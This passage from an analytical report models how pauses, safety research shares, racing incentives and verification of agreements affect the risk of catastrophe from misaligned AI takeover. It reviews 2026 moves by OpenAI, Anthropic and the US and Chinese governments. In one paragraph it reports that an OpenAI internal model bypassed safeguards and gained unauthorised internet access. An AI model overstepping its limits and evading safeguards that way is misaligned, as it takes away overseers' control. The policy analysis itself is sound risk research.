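| Waiting period of 21 months | −6.8 | +6.4 | +12.1 | +16.8 |
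| Safety floor | −29.1 | −14.9 | −7.4 | 0 |

The pauses begin at the best time for each level of productivity, except in the last column, where their dates are fixed.

The waiting period does badly because most of its delay comes late in takeoff, when AI is improving fastest and each month at the current level is most dangerous. This version is also much longer than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggested. If the danger continues after takeoff, the same rule lowers the risk by 29.8 points at the assumed productivity, because what people learn during the delay protects them for much longer.

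Both pauses lower the risk even when nobody learns anything. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, and this overhang lets the company later move through the dangerous levels faster, so it accumulates less state hazard. For a pause at the start, Gan calculates that waiting adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard and the faster passage subtracts 0.201. The result depends on step hazard being the same at any speed. If faster jumps are more dangerous, as people who worry about a hard takeoff believe, catching up after a pause could raise the risk.

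A ceiling on monthly hazard makes the delay less predictable, because the delay depends on how productive safety research is. In the comparison that keeps full-speed risk at 75%, a ceiling of 0.0492 causes a delay of a year if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. In the last case, the company spends so long just below the ceiling that the total risk is 20 percentage points higher than at full speed. A rule that fixes shares of computing power causes the same delay however productive safety research is, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

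### The judgments behind the numbers

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, so Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that requiring safety cases would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. He treats this requirement as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, then calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to lower the risk that much. The group was judging a system of regulation, so even the link between its estimate and a year of safety research is an assumption.

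The result depends heavily on that estimate. If the group had guessed 60% instead of 40%, the same calculation would imply that safety research is less than half as productive. Halving the hazard with all computing power devoted to safety would then take about seven months instead of three.

The 75% is also higher than some other estimates. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5–10%. Lowering the full-speed risk doesn't change the productivity a regulator needs to keep both promises, as long as the hazard ceiling falls with it.

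Two other assumptions probably make safety research look better than it is. The first is that, in the main scenario, everything people learn from weak models works equally well on strong ones. Harms doubts this, arguing that the most dangerous faults may not appear until an AI is strong enough to take over. If half of this knowledge becomes obsolete during takeoff, the strictest learn-first policy can no longer achieve both promised results at the assumed productivity.

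The model also assumes that the danger ends when AI dominates human experts, for example because AI that is still under control helps align its successors. If the final AI instead stays as dangerous as it was at the end of takeoff, and that danger falls only as research continues, a constant safety share paid for by customers leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. Much of the apparent success of these policies therefore depends on what happens after the period the model describes in detail.

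The results are most useful for comparing policies, and the figures of 8% and 46% are not forecasts of what either policy would achieve. Even if every percentage is wrong, it is plausible that early learning protects people for longer and that delay without learning adds state hazard.

### Standing still and speed limits

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner come closer to defending speed in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026). As Gan describes their work, they show that faster technological progress can lower total risk when stagnation is also dangerous. If a civilisation faces a 1% risk of catastrophe each year until it develops a protective technology, its total risk is 63% if that takes 100 years and 39% if it takes 50.

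Progress may also make people willing to give up more consumption for safety, because extra consumption matters less to them as they grow richer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same distinction between danger that grows with time and danger that grows with progress. The main difference is that their model treats technology as one thing that can advance faster or slower, while Gan's lets people move resources from capability to safety, which makes differential technological development possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for speed is strongest when the current state is already dangerous and the next step would make it safer. At the beginning of Gan's takeoff, however, state hazard is only about 0.2% a month, and each advance leads to more dangerous AI.

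In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study what regulators should do when they don't know how people will learn about a technology's dangers. People can learn by doing, which requires using the technology on a larger scale and may spread a dangerous technology irreversibly, or by waiting, which delays its benefits. The economists prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology can grow in a given period, gives the best worst-case guarantee, however people learn and whatever they value.

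They also prove that it is the only policy with this guarantee that doesn't require regulators to bind themselves in advance. This is a practical advantage over Gan's learn-first policies, which require regulators to commit to a plan and keep to it. After six months without AI services or any visible accident, a government might well give in to demands to cut short a planned year of safety research.

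But a speed limit doesn't reserve any computing power for safety research. In Gan's model, a constant limit on capability research raises the risk if people learn nothing in the extra time. Regulators could both limit how fast AI advances and require a minimum share of computing power for safety, with most of the extra safety research done early.

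## Can a developer or country slow down without losing its lead?

A company that moves computing power from capability research to safety may lose customers, investors and staff to a rival that doesn't. If the rival then takes the lead, its safety practices will matter more than those of the company that slowed down. Countries have the same problem, with military power at stake as well as money.

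### Why each side keeps going

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, illustrates the problem with two countries that can each pause capability research or continue it. Higher numbers are better:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| **A continues** | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | A gets 1.0, B gets 1.0 |

Each country values survival at 1 and control over AI at 4. They share control equally if they make the same choice, while a country that continues alone gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one continues and 40% if both continue. Continuing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If both pause, each has a 90% chance of getting 3 (1 for survival and 2 for half the control). Subtracting 0.2 leaves each with an expected payoff of 2.5.

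Whatever B does, A gets more by continuing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get 1.0, although both would prefer the joint pause. Companies competing for a market can end up in the same position.

If continuing alone carried more than a 34% chance of catastrophe, a country that trusted its rival to pause would do better to pause too. It would still continue if it expected the rival to continue, so the obstacle to a joint pause would be distrust rather than the temptation to continue alone.

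*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the winner gains a large advantage, a catastrophe would harm everyone, and competitors race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. A developer might do this if it thinks a rival will build the same dangerous system anyway, because holding back would then give up the advantage without preventing the catastrophe. In Gan's example, by contrast, one country's pause cuts the risk from 40% to 20%.

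### How rivalry reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how competition leads teams to neglect safety. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

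The result depends on enmity, or how much teams mind losing to each other. At an enmity of 0, teams don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can be completely safe, while one that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. If that leader were more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its safety to overtake the leader.

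Their formulas give these chances of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 1:

| Number of teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility between them make these races more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does information about the teams' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak or that a rival is close has more reason to take risks. This complicates proposals for companies to publish how capable their models are. Inspectors could use the figures to enforce a limit, but without a limit, a leader could use them to work out how little safety it needs to give up to stay ahead.

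Companies could reduce enmity by each promising to donate part of any enormous profits from AI, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes. Suppose firms promise half, and value each donated dollar as much as 80 cents they keep. In the example with a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level then rises from 0.4 to 0.72, and the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 28%. However, all the competitors would have to sign, and the winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

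### What one company's restraint achieves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) adds competition to his model of takeoff. Three companies each choose how much computing power to give capability research. A company that speeds up improves its chance of winning the market but endangers all three, and it considers only its own loss.

When the companies race, takeoff follows that model's full-speed path, which lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that maximised their combined payoff would cut capability research from 50% of computing power to 0.06%, lengthen takeoff to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%. If the rule could delay takeoff by no more than a year, the risk would be 47%.

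One company can't achieve much of this alone:

| Share one company chooses for capability research | Share its rivals then choose | Risk if one company slows down | Risk if all three adopt the lower share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

If one company slows down alone, it produces about 27–30% of the benefit of a rule that applies to every company. In these cases, its rivals slow down a little too. If the commercial prize were smaller, a modest slowdown by one company could instead lead its rivals to speed up.

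Gan assumed that racing companies would give half their computing power to capability research, then calculated how much they would have to value arriving first to do so. He did not measure how strongly competition drives them. The case for a common rule doesn't depend on the 75% figure, though. If the risk at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

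In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI had already changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

Both companies nevertheless held back some work later in the year. After its summer pause over Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. An internal model had bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* On 28 September, it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces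 delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI said the September pause had a "real competitive cost", but press accounts give no figure. It also said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The pause was temporary, and Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* notes that OpenAI announced more powerful models in the following months.

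Anthropic kept releasing models too. It announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, six weeks after OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra. Three weeks after the announcement, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run and adopted the 14-day waiting period. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own staff's use of another, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

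Investors didn't seem alarmed. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company's shares rose 8%. But one day's trading is weak evidence of the delay's cost, since the price could have risen for other reasons and the delay won't affect sales until later. At the start of December, it was still unclear whether competitors would delay their own training.

The six-week delay matters more against American rivals than against Chinese ones. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that gap, but nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival.

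A pause will also set a developer back further as AI does more research. OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day worked by its human researchers. Rodriguez points out that if a competitor fully automated its research, a month's pause might put OpenAI several months behind.

### How long the American lead would last

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The second figure is larger because China learns from American advances and would gradually run out of ideas to copy after the stop.

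Suppose the leader is 100 points ahead on some scale of capability. Each month the follower gains 3.4 points from its own research and closes another 13.2% of the remaining gap by learning from the leader. At first it gains 16.6 points a month, which would close the gap in six months. But its gain falls to 10 points a month when the gap is 50 points, and to little more than 3.4 near the end, so it takes 12 months to catch up.

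A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for longer. In Gan's main example, it needs only about 0.9% of its computing power for capability research, because the follower's own research is so slow. If the leader uses 0.5% for capability research and 25% for safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

These results depend heavily on the estimate that catching up takes a year. Nobody has measured what share of Chinese progress comes from American ideas, so Gan inferred it from the estimated lead and catch-up time. The share is about 80% if the lead is six months, but 58% if it is eight. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader and didn't need to copy the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months.

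The United States could try to widen its lead before slowing down. Amodei wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA*. Anthropic has argued that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing gaps in these controls and preventing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

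In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the time it needs to catch up. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months. Better security may therefore delay the follower more than export controls would, although this comparison leaves out how difficult each would be.

### Whether an American slowdown would slow China

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because China would have weaker American models to distil and weaker models and algorithms to steal. A commentary in Lawfare argues that a leader's acceleration often helps its competitors catch up. For example, Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

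*America First* suggests that the United States might be able to control the pace of AI development alone, since no other country can produce a frontier model. This could work for a while if China depends mostly on American advances. But China would still gain on the United States, and LawAI describes the possible objection that a larger lead may bring disproportionately larger economic and military advantages. If so, a government could stay ahead throughout a slowdown and still lose economic or military power it cares about.

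A slowdown can also make the world less safe if the follower keeps racing. Gan finds that a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the chance that either country causes one from 80% to 97%. With a long waiting period, those chances are 68% and 87%. Both rules slow the leader mostly late in takeoff, when a less careful follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability.

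Rules that take effect earlier reduce the risk much more. If the leader gives 5% of its computing power to capability research and 25% to safety, the global risk falls to 41%. If it instead pauses for a year and does safety research, the risk falls to 29%. A joint one-year pause lowers the risk only slightly further, to 27%, but countries can extend a joint pause without letting either overtake the other. A two-year joint pause lowers the risk to 7%.

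Gan assumes here that the danger from both countries ends when either completes takeoff, perhaps because the winner can protect everyone. If each country instead remains dangerous until it completes its own takeoff, the two-year joint pause leaves a 79% risk. Which of these assumptions is used affects the risk far more than whether the pause is joint or one-sided.

### Whether China is in the same race

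People who favour racing usually assume that somebody else is racing too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists this among four assumptions behind the view that a country should try to slow its competitors and avoid rules that slow its own developers. The paper argues that this view has severe problems even for a country that cares only about its own interests.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that China accepted being one or two years behind in models. According to the post, China hoped to gain more from using AI in robots, drones and weapons, and its leaders didn't really believe in superintelligence. JPMorganChase likewise describes the US as concentrating on the frontier and China as focusing increasingly on widespread use.

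If this is right, China would lose relatively little from a limit on frontier models. But a government that doubts superintelligence is possible has little reason to accept foreign inspections to prevent it. Chinese leaders might also become more interested in the frontier if an American pause put it within reach.

### What the two governments have done

The American government's main response has been a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development.

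Gan therefore expects that it won't slow the race. Its audits could still lead to more safety research, but companies might respond by doing more capability research too. In his model, when every company's safety share rises from 5% to 25%, the companies raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls from 75% to about 54%. If there is also a common rule on capability research, the risk falls to about 4%.

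The two governments have also begun to talk. After a summit in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The Institute for Progress recommends using the talks to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. The talks don't oblige either country to slow down, but the two countries could use them to work out what inspectors would need.

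On 30 November, Amodei was still asking the US Congress for binding rules. OpenAI's proposal the same day relied on agreement among companies. It didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

### What inspectors would have to see

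To verify a pause, inspectors would have to know where advanced chips are and whether data centres are training new models or only running existing ones. They would also need some access to research, because a company can develop a better algorithm without building a new data centre. Plan A's declarations, inspections and published research would meet these needs.

Limiting capability itself would require a common way to measure it. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. But Diario TI reports that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures with private code, so outsiders can't check them.

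Inspectors would then have to discover cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Gan shows that this gets harder during a pause. Both countries keep acquiring chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up faster. He works through a 36-month pause using the payoffs in the first table:

| Months into the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Chance of discovery needed each month | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
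|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 3.7% | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.4% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0 to each country, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to almost 32 months, while doubling it would make an agreement not worthwhile from the start. If both countries also did the same verified safety research, cooperation would be worth more and could last about 25 months. In this model, the window for cooperation shrinks because computing power grows, so an agreement that stopped that growth would keep the window from shrinking.

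The monitoring in the table makes cheating unattractive but doesn't reliably prevent it. Inspectors would have about a 32% chance of discovering a secret programme in time, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for in this example.

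A threat to resume development also has to be believable. In Gan's first table, the risk of catastrophe in a race is 40%. If governments believed the risk was 80%, as in his takeoff model, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat would not deter cheating until about six months of safety research had made racing less dangerous. At the same monitoring cost, the agreement would be workable only from about month 6 to month 10.

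The argument assumes that a follower benefits from briefly overtaking the leader even if it doesn't complete takeoff first, perhaps because it could use its temporary lead to sabotage the other country. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the start of the 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader resumes on schedule and still completes takeoff first. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains much less by cheating, and an agreement may last longer than these dates suggest.

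### The obstacle in competition law

Companies can't simply agree to slow down. US competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing on prices or output, and a joint decision to delay new models could look like an agreement to limit output. Customers would wait longer for better models, although they might get more use out of existing ones. Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall.

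Antitrust law leaves some room for cooperation. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and the development of industry standards. This means weighing an agreement's effects instead of condemning it automatically. He thinks the guidance supports treating safety and pacing standards differently from price agreements, but that it doesn't prove an exemption would be harmless.

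Even the White House accord might raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards. A law that set the same limit for every company would be legally safer than a private agreement, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another. It would also bind companies that didn't want to join.

### What would show that a shared slowdown can hold

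Anthropic's delay offers an early test of how rivals respond when one company waits. If other companies published when they start large training runs and how much computing power they use for capability research, outsiders could see whether they slowed down, kept the same pace or sped up during the delay. The same information would help test Gan's prediction that rivals slow down a little when one company shows great restraint.

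A longer American slowdown could show how much China relies on American advances. If the best Chinese models also improved more slowly, the AI Futures Project's argument would look stronger. If they kept improving at the same rate, the estimate that China needs a year to catch up would probably be too long. Six weeks is probably too short to tell. Researchers would also have to account for changes in China's chip supply.

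Governments could test inspections before relying on them. With the government's permission, a company could hide a small training run in one of several data centres, and inspectors could try to find it. Repeating the exercise would show how often inspectors succeed and how long they take. The test should include restarting a paused project, because in Gan's example each month needed to respond shortens the agreement by about four months.

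An agreement between two countries to slow down would face its hardest test when inspectors found a real violation. The other country would have to respond quickly enough that cheating brought no advantage, but without starting a race that neither could stop. If both countries then returned to the agreed limits, we would have much more reason to believe that a shared slowdown could last.
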